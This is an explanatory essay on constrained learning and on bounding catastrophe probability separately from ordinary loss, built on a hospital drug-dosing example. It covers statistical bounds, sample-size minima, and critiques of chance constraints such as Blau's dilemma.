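# Bounding the probability of catastrophe separately from ordinary loss in constrained learning

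## What does it mean to limit catastrophe separately from ordinary loss?

Constrained learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model must meet a stated requirement, such as fairness between groups of people or robustness to tampered inputs, while keeping its average error small. When the concern is a rare disaster, the requirement is a limit on how often the disaster may happen. Engineers often instead assign the disaster a large penalty and add it to the everyday error, so that training minimizes a single number.

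Suppose a model proposes drug doses for hospital patients. The ordinary loss for each patient is the distance between the proposed dose and the best one, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The ordinary risk is the average of this loss over the distribution of patients the model will be used for. A catastrophe occurs when the proposed dose kills the patient, which is very rare. The ordinary loss cannot properly reflect how bad this is, because a lethal dose scores at most 1, and a uselessly weak dose might also score 1.

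### Two ways of writing the problem

Write E[...] for an average over the distribution of patients, and p for the catastrophe frequency, the probability that a new patient dies of the dose. The penalty formulation is

minimise E[ordinary loss] + K × p

where K is the cost of one death in units of ordinary loss. With K at 100,000, one death weighs as much as the worst possible ordinary loss on 100,000 patients. For a single patient the combined loss is the ordinary loss, plus K if the patient dies, so it can fall anywhere between 0 and K + 1. The constrained formulation is

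minimise E[ordinary loss] subject to p ≤ alpha

where alpha is the limit, the largest catastrophe frequency that the hospital will allow. A model is feasible if its true p is at or below alpha, and among the feasible models the one with the smallest ordinary risk wins. A model that kills half as often as the limit allows earns no credit for it.

The first formulation requires the hospital to decide how many dosing errors are as bad as one death, while the second requires a ceiling on deaths. If the hospital wants a ceiling, a penalty is an awkward way to get it, because someone must find the K that produces the right frequency of deaths. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, point out that suitable penalties often depend on the problem and interact when there are several. They add that the guarantees of classical learning theory apply to the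 penalised total, so they don't establish whether the requirement itself is met.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this failure in an experiment that used a metabolic simulator to tune insulin doses for a person with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm penalised low blood sugar in its objective, but still often returned treatments that made it more common than under the starting treatment. An algorithm with an explicit constraint against any such increase never did so in 200 trials, partly because it could keep the starting treatment, whereas the standard algorithm changed it every time.

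### Why the catastrophe has a range of 1

The catastrophe indicator equals 1 if the patient dies of the dose and 0 otherwise. If the probability of death is p, the indicator's average is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. For example, if 3 patients in 10,000 die, the indicators add up to 3 and average 0.0003. A limit on a probability is therefore a limit on an average, and every statistical tool for averages applies to it.

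The indicator also has a range of 1, however terrible the event. It would still have been 1 if everyone on the ward had died. Severity is accounted for in alpha, the frequency of catastrophe that people choose to tolerate before any data come in, which should be smaller for worse events. The range of the combined loss, by contrast, grows with K, and the uncertainty of an estimated average can grow with the range.

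Limiting the average loss does not necessarily limit the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a hospital limits the average overdose to 1 milligram per patient, and 1,000 milligrams too much is lethal. A model that gives every patient 1 milligram too much meets this limit and kills nobody. A model that doses 999 patients perfectly and gives the thousandth an extra 1,000 milligrams also meets it, but kills that patient. Such a limit is an expected-cost constraint, which restricts the average of a cost that may take many values. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), which deals with decisions made in sequence, notes that guarantees for expected-cost constraints do not directly control the probability of a violation. A chance constraint does control it, by requiring that an event have at most a stated probability. However, it treats a barely lethal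 overdose the same as one five times as large, because it counts only whether the event happened.

*Everywhere Learning* (2026) studies the limiting case where alpha is zero, so a requirement must hold throughout the data distribution. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes a positive alpha as a compromise, because meeting the requirement everywhere could be impractical or even impossible.

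### Where the idea comes from

Capping one kind of error while minimising another is older than machine learning. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, studied rules for accepting or rejecting a statistical hypothesis, any of which can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. They recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, and held that mathematics can show how to control the two errors but cannot settle whether convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. So they fixed the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis at a small level and, among all rules with that level, chose the one most likely to reject the hypothesis when a specified alternative is true.

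Rules at the same level can differ in how often they miss a real change. In one of their examples, two tests each used five observations and had a 1% chance of false rejection. The best test missed a doubling of the standard deviation 42% of the time, while a test built on the ordinary sample variance missed it 49% of the time.

Neyman and Pearson used the penalty formulation in the same paper to solve the constrained one. To find the best rule, they minimised the chance of a false rejection minus k times the chance of a correct one, with no side condition. They chose the weight k so that the rule would have exactly the level they had fixed beforehand, not by judging how bad each error is. They also assumed that one false rejection is as bad as another: "It is the frequency of these errors that matters". The catastrophe indicator likewise treats one death as being as bad as another.

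Operations research arrived at a similar form through planning problems. Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) dealt with planning over time under uncertainty and included an industrial example. Their method "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits", as they wrote in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963). *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compared it with stochastic programming with recourse, a rival method that penalizes corrections made after the uncertainty resolves, and judged chance-constrained programming seriously deficient for modelling practical decisions.

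Neyman and Pearson assumed that the probabilities under each hypothesis were known, but a learning system has only data. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, adapted the 1933 scheme to that setting and illustrated it with tumour diagnosis. Missing a malignant tumour is far worse than flagging a benign one, so the classifier should keep the rate of missed malignant tumours below alpha and minimise the rate of false alarms. The limit applies within one class, here to the share of malignant tumours that the classifier misses, and not to the share of all patients who have a missed tumour. These shares can differ greatly, so a limit needs to specify which population it refers to. If the drug is lethal only to the 1 patient in 100 with a certain allergy, then a model whose decisions kill 1% of allergic patients kills 1 in 10,000 of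 all patients.

### From a sample to a statement about the true frequency

The hospital never observes p. It has a sample of n patient records, which in the simplest theory are independent draws from the same distribution as future patients. It can use the sample to compute the empirical ordinary risk, which is the average ordinary loss in the sample, and the empirical catastrophe frequency, which is the number of deaths divided by n. The true values are averages over the whole distribution, so a model with no deaths in the sample meets the limit there but may still be infeasible.

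The danger is greater when the same records are used to choose the model, because a flexible enough family of models will contain one that fits them by luck. The usual measure of flexibility for a family of yes-or-no models is its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the largest number of suitably placed cases on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. Cutoffs on one measurement, with "yes" above the cutoff, have VC dimension 1, and straight lines dividing a plane have VC dimension 3. A family that can produce every pattern on arbitrarily large sets of cases has infinite VC dimension.

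The hospital wants an out-of-sample guarantee, which *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes as an assurance that conclusions from finite data stay valid for unseen data. A bound based on a random sample can be false through bad luck alone. For example, a model that kills 1 patient in 5,000 has about a 1 in 400 chance of causing no deaths among 30,000 patients. The confidence error, delta, is the probability over the draw of the data that the stated bound is false.

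In the statement "at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence", alpha is 0.0001 and delta is 0.05. Alpha limits the risk to patients, so if the statement is true and the model treats a million of them, the expected number of deaths is at most 100. Delta is the limit on the chance that a sample leads to a false statement. If many hospitals each drew a fresh sample and did the same calculation, no more than about 5% of them would issue a false statement. A hospital with a false statement has a model that kills more often than 1 in 10,000 for as long as it stays in use, and delta does not limit how much more often. Tightening alpha to one in a million, with delta still at 0.05, would still allow a 5% chance of a false statement.

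The 95% is also not the probability that this particular hospital's statement is true. Similarly, Neyman and Pearson explained that their tests keep people from being wrong too often in the long run but don't show whether any single conclusion is right.

In symbols, the guarantee is

Pr(p ≤ alpha) ≥ 1 − delta

where the outer probability runs over the data and p, itself a probability over patients, belongs to the model that came out of those data. Thomas and colleagues build their algorithms around constraints of this shape. Their wording can trip a reader up, because they call delta a limit on "the admissible probability of undesirable behavior". The behaviour in question is the algorithm's returning an unacceptable model, and not a bad outcome for one patient.

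### Two bounds

Two standard results let us derive a statement of this kind from a sample. In the form given here, both require independent cases and a model chosen before seeing the sample.

Hoeffding's bound works for any average of bounded values. If each of n independent values lies in an interval of length B, its range, then with probability at least 1 − delta

true average ≤ sample average + B × √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) )

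The last term is the width of the bound. According to MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, the chance that the sum of n such values differs from its expectation by t or more in a given direction is at most exp(−2t² / (nB²)). The formula above comes from setting t to n times the width, setting this expression equal to delta, and solving for the width.

No single case can move the sample average by more than B/n. The average can fall far below the true risk only if many independent cases have unusually low losses, and the probability of that falls exponentially as n grows. Halving the width takes four times as much data, and doubling the range doubles the width. The ordinary loss has a range of 1, so with 10,000 patients and a delta of 0.05, the width is about 0.012. A sample average of 0.150 then supports the claim that the true ordinary risk is at most about 0.162.

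The catastrophe indicator has the same range and so the same width, but 0.012 is no help against a limit of 0.0001. Hoeffding's bound uses nothing except the range, and it makes the same allowance for an event that happens once in 10,000 cases as for a coin toss. The zero-event binomial bound exploits the rarity. If the sample contains no catastrophe at all, the hospital may state, with confidence error delta, that

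p ≤ 1 − delta^(1/n), which is about ln(1/delta) / n

A model with catastrophe frequency p gets through n independent cases without a catastrophe with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is above 1 − delta^(1/n), that probability is below delta. So a hospital that claims p is at most 1 − delta^(1/n) whenever it sees n cases without a death will be wrong with probability at most delta. The approximation ln(1/delta)/n is always slightly larger than the exact value, so using it is conservative.

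At 95% confidence ln(1/delta) is almost exactly 3, which gives a rule of thumb known to doctors: after n patients without the event, with n above 30, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this when a report lists no complications. For the dosing model, a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence requires 29,956 patients with no deaths. If one of them dies, this formula no longer applies, and the binomial bound for one event gives a higher limit for the same number of patients. The hospital can also accept a higher limit in exchange for more confidence without collecting new data. For example, 30,000 records with no deaths support a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence or 1 in 6,500 at 99% confidence.

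## How much does separation improve the statistical bound?

Separating catastrophes from ordinary loss can shrink the bound on expected harm a hundredfold, but only because it lets the hospital use a bound suited to rare events. A similar bound on the combined loss is about as tight.

Suppose the hospital finalizes its dosing model before testing it on 100,000 new patients. Nobody dies, and the ordinary loss averages 0.150. Each death counts as a loss of K = 1,000,000, and the hospital wants 95% confidence, so delta is 0.05. The hospital needs to bound K × p, the expected loss from deaths per patient, where p is the probability that a patient dies. If K × p equals 1, deaths add as much to the average loss as if every patient had the worst possible ordinary loss.

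### One bound on the combined loss

Since nobody died, the combined loss also averages 0.150 in the sample. Its range is still K + 1, because a single death would have scored at least 1,000,000. Hoeffding's bound therefore has a width of

1,000,001 × √( ln(20) / 200,000 ) ≈ 3,870

So the hospital can only say that the true average is at most about 3,870. For the average to be that high, the model would have to kill about 3.9 patients in 1,000. Such a model would kill 387 of the 100,000 patients on average, and its chance of killing none would be about 1 in 10^168.

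Hoeffding's bound allows this absurd possibility because it does not depend on how much the loss varies. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, call this a drawback and offer a bound that depends on the sample variance.

### Two bounds, one for each part

The hospital can instead make one statement about the ordinary risk and another about p. Either could be false, so it gives each a confidence error of 0.025. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 0.05, even if the two errors tend to occur together.

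The ordinary loss has a range of 1, and Hoeffding's bound with delta at 0.025 has a width of about 0.0043. The ordinary risk is therefore at most about 0.154. For the catastrophe frequency, the zero-event bound gives

p ≤ ln(40) / 100,000 ≈ 3.7 in 100,000

Multiplying by K gives an expected cost of at most about 37, compared with 3,870 before.

The indicator's range of 1 does not explain this improvement, because multiplying by K cancels the millionfold narrowing that the smaller range provides. If the hospital applies Hoeffding's bound to the indicator, it learns only that p is at most 0.0043, and K times that is about 4,300. This is slightly worse than the bound on the combined loss, because each statement now has only half of delta.

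The improvement comes from the zero-event bound, which uses the fact that a rare event's frequency varies little from sample to sample. An indicator with average p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.00004 for an event with a frequency of 3.7 in 100,000. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, attributes the difference between the square-root and exact binomial bounds to this fall in variance. In his example, a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 cases. The square-root formula gives a range of 0.26 to 0.50 for its true error rate, and the exact binomial calculation gives a modestly narrower range of 0.30 to 0.47. With no events in 100,000 cases, the exact calculation gives an upper limit 116 times lower than the square-root formula does.

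Splitting delta has a much smaller effect. If the hospital made no claim about the ordinary risk and used all of delta on p, the bound on expected cost would be 30 instead of 37. If it instead used 0.049 for p and 0.001 for the ordinary risk, the bound would be about 30.2, and the width for the ordinary risk would grow only from 0.0043 to 0.0059. The effect is also modest with several kinds of catastrophe. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) gives the standard correction for k kinds of event, which replaces ln(1/delta) with ln(k/delta). With ten kinds of catastrophe, none of them observed, the limit on each would rise from 3.0/n to 5.3/n.

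The figure of 37 is an upper limit, and it would be the same if the drug were harmless. Drug regulators face this problem with side effects that no trial participant had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours using the limit of 3/n, known as the rule of three, to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. The review warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

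### Using the variance of the combined loss

The hospital could also keep the combined loss whole and choose a better bound for it. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance V, which the hospital can compute from its records. For independent losses with range B, with probability at least 1 − delta,

true average ≤ sample average + √( 2V ln(2/delta) / n ) + 7B ln(2/delta) / (3(n − 1))

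With no deaths, every combined loss in the sample lies between 0 and 1, so V is at most about 0.25 and the square-root term is at most about 0.0043. The last term does not depend on V, and with B at 1,000,001 it is about 86. That is worse than 37 by a factor of 7/3, but 45 times better than Hoeffding's bound on the same combined loss.

The factor comes from having to estimate the variance. Bennett's inequality, an older result, uses the true variance, and its last term is only B ln(1/delta)/(3n). However, nobody can observe the true variance, and a sample without deaths may greatly understate it. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000, deaths would give the combined loss a standard deviation of about 3,200, yet a sample of 100,000 would have a 37% chance of containing none. In their proof, Maurer and Pontil add an allowance for a sample variance that is too low, which accounts for six sevenths of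 their last term.

Leaving out that allowance is dangerous. A common shortcut treats the sample average as normally distributed and reports an interval of two standard errors either side of it. As Langford points out, this interval has zero width when the sample contains no errors, so the classifier appears perfect. For example, *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a 0.67% chance that an event with a true frequency of 1 in 200 never appears in 1,000 trials.

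A tighter bound on the combined loss comes from Hoeffding himself. Langford notes that the relative-entropy bound for counts of errors also holds for sums of any independent values between 0 and 1. Divide the combined loss by its range, and let q be the sample average and m the true average after this rescaling. If m is larger than q, then with probability at least 1 − delta

q ln(q/m) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m)) ≤ ln(1/delta) / n

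The left side of the inequality measures how far apart two frequencies are. When the frequencies are near zero, it grows much faster than the squared difference used in the square-root formula. In the example, q is 0.00000015. Multiplying the largest m that satisfies the inequality by the range gives an upper bound of about 31 on the true average. This is lower than the 37 from the separate bounds because a single bound can use all of delta.

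The table compares the methods. The last column gives the number of patients needed to reduce the width to 1, assuming that all of them survive and the ordinary loss still averages 0.150.

| Method | Width with 100,000 patients | Patients needed for a width of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding on the combined loss | 3,870 | 1.5 trillion |
| Hoeffding on the indicator, times K | 4,300 | 1.8 trillion |
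| Empirical Bernstein on the combined loss | 86 | 8.6 million |
| Zero-event bound on the indicator, times K | 37 | 3.7 million |
| Relative-entropy bound on the combined loss | 31 | 4.3 million |

A single death would loosen the better bounds but leave them useful. The exact binomial limit on the expected loss from deaths would rise from 37 to about 56. The empirical Bernstein bound would limit the average combined loss to about 123, including 10 from the observed death averaged over 100,000 patients.

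### What separation does provide

Separating the losses therefore does little or nothing to improve the hospital's bound on the expected combined loss, but it does give a useful bound on the ordinary risk. Even the best bound on the combined loss, 31, is too large to constrain the ordinary risk, which can never exceed 1. The separate bound of 0.154 would stay the same even if K were a billion. It is also precise enough for comparing models. If another model's ordinary loss averaged 0.170 on another 100,000 patients, that model would be clearly worse at everyday dosing, whatever loss is assigned to a death.

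The claim about p does not require an agreed K either. People who disagree about how large a loss K to assign to a death can still accept the same bound on how often deaths occur. With p at most 3.7 in 100,000, the expected loss from deaths is at most 0.37 if K is 10,000 and at most 369 if K is 10 million. Recombining the two parts restores the full dependence on K, so a tenfold larger K gives a tenfold larger bound.

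None of this depends on how the hospital trained the model. The hospital can minimise a combined loss in training and still record ordinary losses and deaths separately when it tests the model.

### How many clean cases any method needs

The methods in the table differ enormously in how much data they need, but there is a minimum that no method can avoid. Suppose a procedure certifies that p is at most alpha whenever n independent patients all survive. Apply it to a model whose p is just above alpha. The certificate would then be false, and the procedure would issue it with a probability of about (1 − alpha)^n. To keep that probability at or below delta, the hospital needs

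n ≥ ln(1/delta) / (−ln(1 − alpha)), which is about ln(1/delta) / alpha

The argument holds whatever the procedure computes. The procedure could also use the ordinary losses, but without further assumptions they don't help, because two models can have the same distribution of ordinary losses and different death rates. Better algebra can't improve the zero-event bound either. The bound is conservative for safer models but exact for a model whose death rate is right at the limit, and Painsky notes that the rule of three is tight only in this sense.

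To certify that K × p is at most 1, the hospital must show that p is at most 1 in 1,000,000. At 95% confidence, this takes about 3 million patients without a death. The hospital needs just as many if it works with the combined loss, because adding the two losses together gives no new information about deaths. With only 100,000 records, none showing a death, it can certify that K × p is at most 1 only if K is no more than about 33,000.

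The minimum number of patients grows in proportion to K, whereas Hoeffding's bound on the combined loss needs data in proportion to K², which is why the table has trillions in some rows and millions in others. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many patients, while making the limit alpha ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

*A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, quotes a lower bound of this form that Blumer and colleagues published in the 1980s. Any algorithm that learns a nontrivial class of yes-or-no rules to within error alpha, with probability at least 1 − delta, needs a number of examples at least proportional to ln(1/delta)/alpha. The paper's own theorem adds a requirement that grows with the VC dimension. Both results hold even with unlimited computing power. They concern learning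 a rule, which is harder than testing a fixed one, and the earlier theorem leaves the constant of proportionality unspecified.

For testing, the constant is 1. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to tests in which evaluators try to provoke an AI model into harmful answers. To have less than a 5% chance of passing a model that produces harm once in 100 trials, an evaluator needs 299 trials with no harmful answers. The requirement rises to 2,995 trials for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and 299,572 for 1 in 100,000. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. A model that produces harm once in 10,000 prompts would have an 81% chance of passing all 2,100. Kaur attributes the bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), although the drug-safety review traces discussion of the rule of three in medicine to 1975.

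Testing the minimum number of patients doesn't ensure that a good model will pass. A model whose true death rate is half the limit has only about a 22% chance of getting through them without a death. To have a 90% chance, a model needs a death rate about 28 times lower than the limit. The hospital can also plan in advance to keep testing after one death. If it divides delta equally between the two stages, a model passes after about 3.7/alpha patients with no deaths, or after about 5.6/alpha in total with one. Without that division, the second chance to pass would push the confidence error above 0.05.

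The minimum applies to evidence made up only of random cases. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a program's failure rate at 1 in a billion would take about 3 billion runs without a failure. It proposes proving mathematically that the program is correct on most of its inputs, so that only the rest need sampling. If the hospital could prove that its model never gives a lethal dose to 99% of patients, it could certify an overall limit of 1 in 1,000,000 by showing that the death rate among the other 1% is at most 1 in 10,000. That would take about 30,000 patients drawn from that group, instead of 3 million from everyone. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the number of samples, but does so by making assumptions about how quickly extreme events become rarer.

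## Does a frequency limit lead to the same decisions as a large penalty?

A given limit often leads to the same choice as some penalty K. In other cases, the limit leads the hospital to choose a model that it would not choose under any penalty. Under some limits, an accurate forecast also makes a decision-maker worse off. These differences don't depend on sample size, so we assume from here on that the hospital knows the true ordinary risk and the true p of every model.

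### The price that a limit implies

We can plot each model as a point, with p on the horizontal axis and ordinary risk on the vertical axis. The hospital can ignore any model that another model beats on one axis and at least matches on the other. The remaining points form a trade-off curve that slopes downwards, because along it the hospital can lower ordinary risk only by accepting more deaths.

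Suppose the dosing model has a setting for caution, and that the curve is

ordinary risk = 0.10 + 0.000001 / p

With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the hospital operates at the limit, where the ordinary risk is 0.11. The slope of the curve there is −100, so relaxing the limit slightly would reduce ordinary risk by 100 units per unit of p. This rate is the multiplier, which has the same units as K. It is the penalty per death that the limit implies, because the hospital chose not to prevent a few more deaths by accepting about 100 units of ordinary loss for each.

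A hospital that minimised the combined loss with K at 100 would have picked the same setting. On this curve the combined loss is smallest when p = √(0.000001 / K), which is 1 in 10,000 when K is 100. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the ordinary risk is 0.20 and the multiplier is 10,000, so a limit ten times tighter implies a price a hundred times higher. (Multipliers also serve as adjustable weights in training, but here they only describe a decision.)

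The two rules lead to different decisions when the curve changes. On a ward with sicker patients, the curve might be 0.10 + 0.000004 / p. If that ward keeps the limit of 1 in 10,000, the implied penalty K rises from 100 to 400. If it keeps K at 100 instead, its death rate doubles to 2 in 10,000.

An economist might object to a uniform limit on these grounds. If the wards have the same number of patients, the hospital could lower the first ward's limit to 0.67 in 10,000 and raise the second's to 1.33 in 10,000. The expected number of deaths would not change, the average ordinary risk would fall from 0.125 to 0.1225, and both wards would have a multiplier of 225. However, patients on the second ward would be twice as likely to die of a dose as those on the first, which a uniform limit prevents.

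### A model that no penalty selects

The curves above are convex, meaning that they flatten steadily as p grows. A hospital that has only a few models to choose from may face something more irregular:

| Model | Ordinary risk | p | Combined loss, K = 10 | Combined loss, K = 100 | Combined loss, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.0005 | 0.195 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
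| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The hospital chooses A if K is below 100 and C if K is above 100. It never chooses B, because B has a lower combined loss than C only if K is below 20, and a lower combined loss than A only if K is above 180. But with a limit of 0.0005, A is infeasible and the hospital chooses B, which has the lower ordinary risk of the two feasible models.

The chart shows why. Minimising the combined loss amounts to sliding a ruler with slope −K upwards until it touches a point. B lies above the straight line between A and C, so the ruler always touches A or C first. A hospital that wants a death rate between 0 and 1 in 1,000 therefore cannot get one by adjusting K. At K = 99 it uses a model that causes 100 deaths per 100,000 patients, and at K = 101 one that causes none.

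The same kind of jump occurred in simulated Mars landings. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) used real terrain data to plan where a rover should aim to land. They minimised the distance the rover would have to drive to its science targets, subject to a limit on the probability of landing on a rock or a steep slope. Their method adds a penalty for failure and searches for a penalty at which the plan meets the limit.

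| Limit on failure | Penalty found | Actual failure probability | Expected driving distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.0160% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

When the failure probability was limited to 0.1%, the plan was about six times safer than required. No penalty gives a failure probability of exactly 0.1%, because at a penalty of around 800 the best aiming point jumps from one science target to another with fewer obstacles nearby. Ono and colleagues show that the plan's expected drive was at most 0.67 metres longer than the shortest possible within the limit.

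The table also shows how odd an implied penalty can be. A mission that sets the limit at 1% and plans up to it treats the loss of a rover as equivalent to about 725 metres of driving.

### Choosing by coin flip

The hospital could also meet the limit of 0.0005 exactly by flipping a fair coin for each patient and using A on heads and C on tails. The death rate would be half of 0.001, and the ordinary risk would be 0.15, compared with 0.19 for B. With weighted coins, the hospital can reach any point on the line between A and C. This makes the trade-off curve convex, and every limit between 0 and 0.001 then has a multiplier of 100.

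It is not obvious that a hospital should do this. Before the flip, each patient is as likely to die as under B and can expect a better dose, which is a good reason to use the coin. After the flip, half the patients receive a dose from a model whose doses kill 1 in 1,000, twice the limit. The doctor knows which patients these are, and so will the family of anyone who dies. The argument for the coin is weaker still if the hospital flips it only once, when it installs the system. Half of the hospitals that did so would use A for every patient, and those patients would not benefit from the chance that the coin could have landed the other way.

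Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, list randomised solutions among the properties of limits that engineers may find unpalatable. The need to randomise comes from the limit. Under a penalty, the loss of a mixture of two models is the average of their losses, which is never below the smaller of the two, so the hospital never gains by choosing between them at random.

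A hospital considering the coin should first look for a better way to divide its patients. Suppose all the deaths under A occur among the 10% of patients who have kidney disease. If the hospital gives those patients C and everyone else A, nobody dies, and the ordinary risk is 0.11, provided each model is about equally accurate in both groups. The coin makes sense only if the hospital can't tell in advance which patients A endangers.

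### The safer design that costs a penny more

Bordley and Pollock have a more serious complaint about limits. If the limit on the probability of failure is 1%, an engineer who minimises cost subject to that limit will always choose a design that fails with a probability of exactly 1% over one that never fails but costs a penny more. The engineer may never even learn that the safer design existed.

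They argue that this could be expensive in court. Under modern product liability law, a company can be liable if its design injures someone and a design that cost negligibly more would have prevented the injury. The engineer would then have to defend the method itself, and the plaintiff's attorney could point out that it almost always violates decision analysts' standards for logical choice.

The hospital's choice of B has this flaw. Switching to C would prevent every death for an extra 0.01 of ordinary risk, or 20 units of ordinary loss per death prevented, but the hospital declines. It also refuses to switch from B to A, which would save 180 units of ordinary loss for each additional death. The hospital therefore accepts a death to save 20 units but not to save 180. Bordley and Pollock describe the general pattern: under a limit, safety has overriding importance when the failure probability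 is above the limit and negligible importance when it is below.

The Mars simulations include a case similar to the penny example. A mission planned to the 1% limit would have a 1 in 101 chance of a failed landing. Driving 7 metres further, on a route of about 640 metres, would reduce that chance to 1 in 6,250.

For the same reason, a decision made under a limit may not depend on the size of the stakes. Suppose a company would earn 2 units of profit from a product without a safety device and 1 unit with it, and the product meets the limit either way. The company leaves the device out whether a unit is a few dollars or a hundred billion. Bordley and Pollock note that the law may well treat the two cases differently.

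If no price can be put on a death, so that it cannot be compared with dosing errors, the hospital's limit would have to be zero rather than 0.0005, and it would have to choose C. This view conflicts with the Archimedean axiom of decision theory, under which a small enough chance of a terrible outcome is worth accepting for a sufficiently valuable gain. Bordley and Pollock cite an earlier review that found this to be the only standard axiom a rational person could defensibly reject. But they add that someone who rejects it, and regards any chance of failure as infinitely worse than none, should consider only designs that cannot fail. In engineering, this typically leaves no design at all, or none that anyone can afford.

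Their own proposal is to treat the budget as uncertain and choose the design most likely both to stay within it and to work. Suppose the budget is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000. A $500 design that fails 1% of the time has a 49.5% chance of doing both. A design that never fails does better if it costs less than $505, so the engineer will pay up to $5 more to remove the risk. This brings back a trade-off between cost and safety without requiring anyone to put a dollar value on failure, although someone must still supply the probabilities for the budget.

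Another, simpler remedy, which Bordley and Pollock mention but consider laborious, is to solve the problem for several limits and see how much the objective worsens each time the limit is tightened. A hospital that did this would see C before choosing B.

### When an accurate forecast raises the expected cost

Blau's dilemma is a different objection, about the value of new information. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974), information has negative value under a limit, and perfect information is worth even less than a sample.

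A small example reproduces both results. A builder is planning a bridge for a site where the probability of a flood is 4%. The cheap design fails if and only if there is a flood, and flood protection costs an extra 100. The limit on the probability of failure is 5%. The cheap design fails with probability 4%, which is within the limit, so the builder chooses it.

Now suppose that a perfect forecast arrives before construction, and that the limit applies to the probability of failure given the forecast. The cheap design is safe if no flood is forecast but certain to fail if one is, in which case the builder must pay for protection. A flood is forecast 4% of the time, which raises the expected extra cost from 0 to 4. A builder who cares only about meeting the limit as cheaply as possible would therefore pay up to 4 to avoid hearing the forecast.

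An imperfect forecast can be less harmful to the builder than a perfect one. Suppose it predicts half of all floods and never gives a false alarm. The builder then pays for protection 2% of the time, for an expected cost of 2. Without a warning, the probability of a flood is 2.04%, so the cheap design still meets the limit. The forecast is worth −2, compared with −4 for a perfect one. Blau found the same ordering, but it isn't universal. A vague forecast that gives a warning 20% of the time, including before every flood, would cost the builder 20.

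The perfect forecast lowers the failure probability from 4% to 0, but the builder's rule assigns no value to this reduction because the cheap design already met the limit. With a penalty of K = 1,000 for a failure, the forecast would be worth 36 to the same builder, because it would reduce the combined cost from 40 with the cheap design to 4.

The anomaly disappears if the limit applies to the overall probability of failure, averaged over all possible forecasts. The builder can then ignore the forecast and use the cheap design, which fails 4% of the time and costs nothing extra. Every plan available without the forecast is still available with it, so the forecast can't raise the cost of the best plan and may lower it. If the limit were 3%, a builder without a forecast would have to pay 100 for protection, whereas one with a perfect forecast could pay only when a flood was coming, at an expected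 cost of 4.

However, the repair creates a worse problem than the anomaly. A builder who is certain that a flood is coming can leave the bridge unprotected and still meet the 5% limit, because the calculation also includes the times when no flood was forecast. Few people would accept that defence after the bridge collapsed. With any penalty above 100, the builder would pay for the protection. Anyone who sets a limit therefore has to decide what information the probability should take into account, because an overall limit lets a decision-maker ignore a known danger, while a limit that applies after each forecast can make it cheaper not to look for danger.

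### The argument over Blau's example

Charnes and Cooper, who invented chance-constrained programming, defended it in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They objected that Blau had moved beyond his example to hint at various complaints, philosophical and otherwise, about classical statistics and its relation to chance-constrained programming, without developing them. That may be a fair criticism of Blau's wider claims, but the arithmetic of the flood example doesn't depend on them.

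Hogan, Morris and Thompson broadened the criticism in 1981. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* distinguished mathematical equivalence from economic equivalence. A planner can often choose a limit and a penalty that produce the same solution, as with the limit of 1 in 10,000 and K = 100 above, but the two don't necessarily express the same preferences. The paper also reviewed published applications and found little evidence that people used limits with the necessary care. Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that their critics had condemned the whole method using a very simple, contrived example, and had analysed that example incorrectly.

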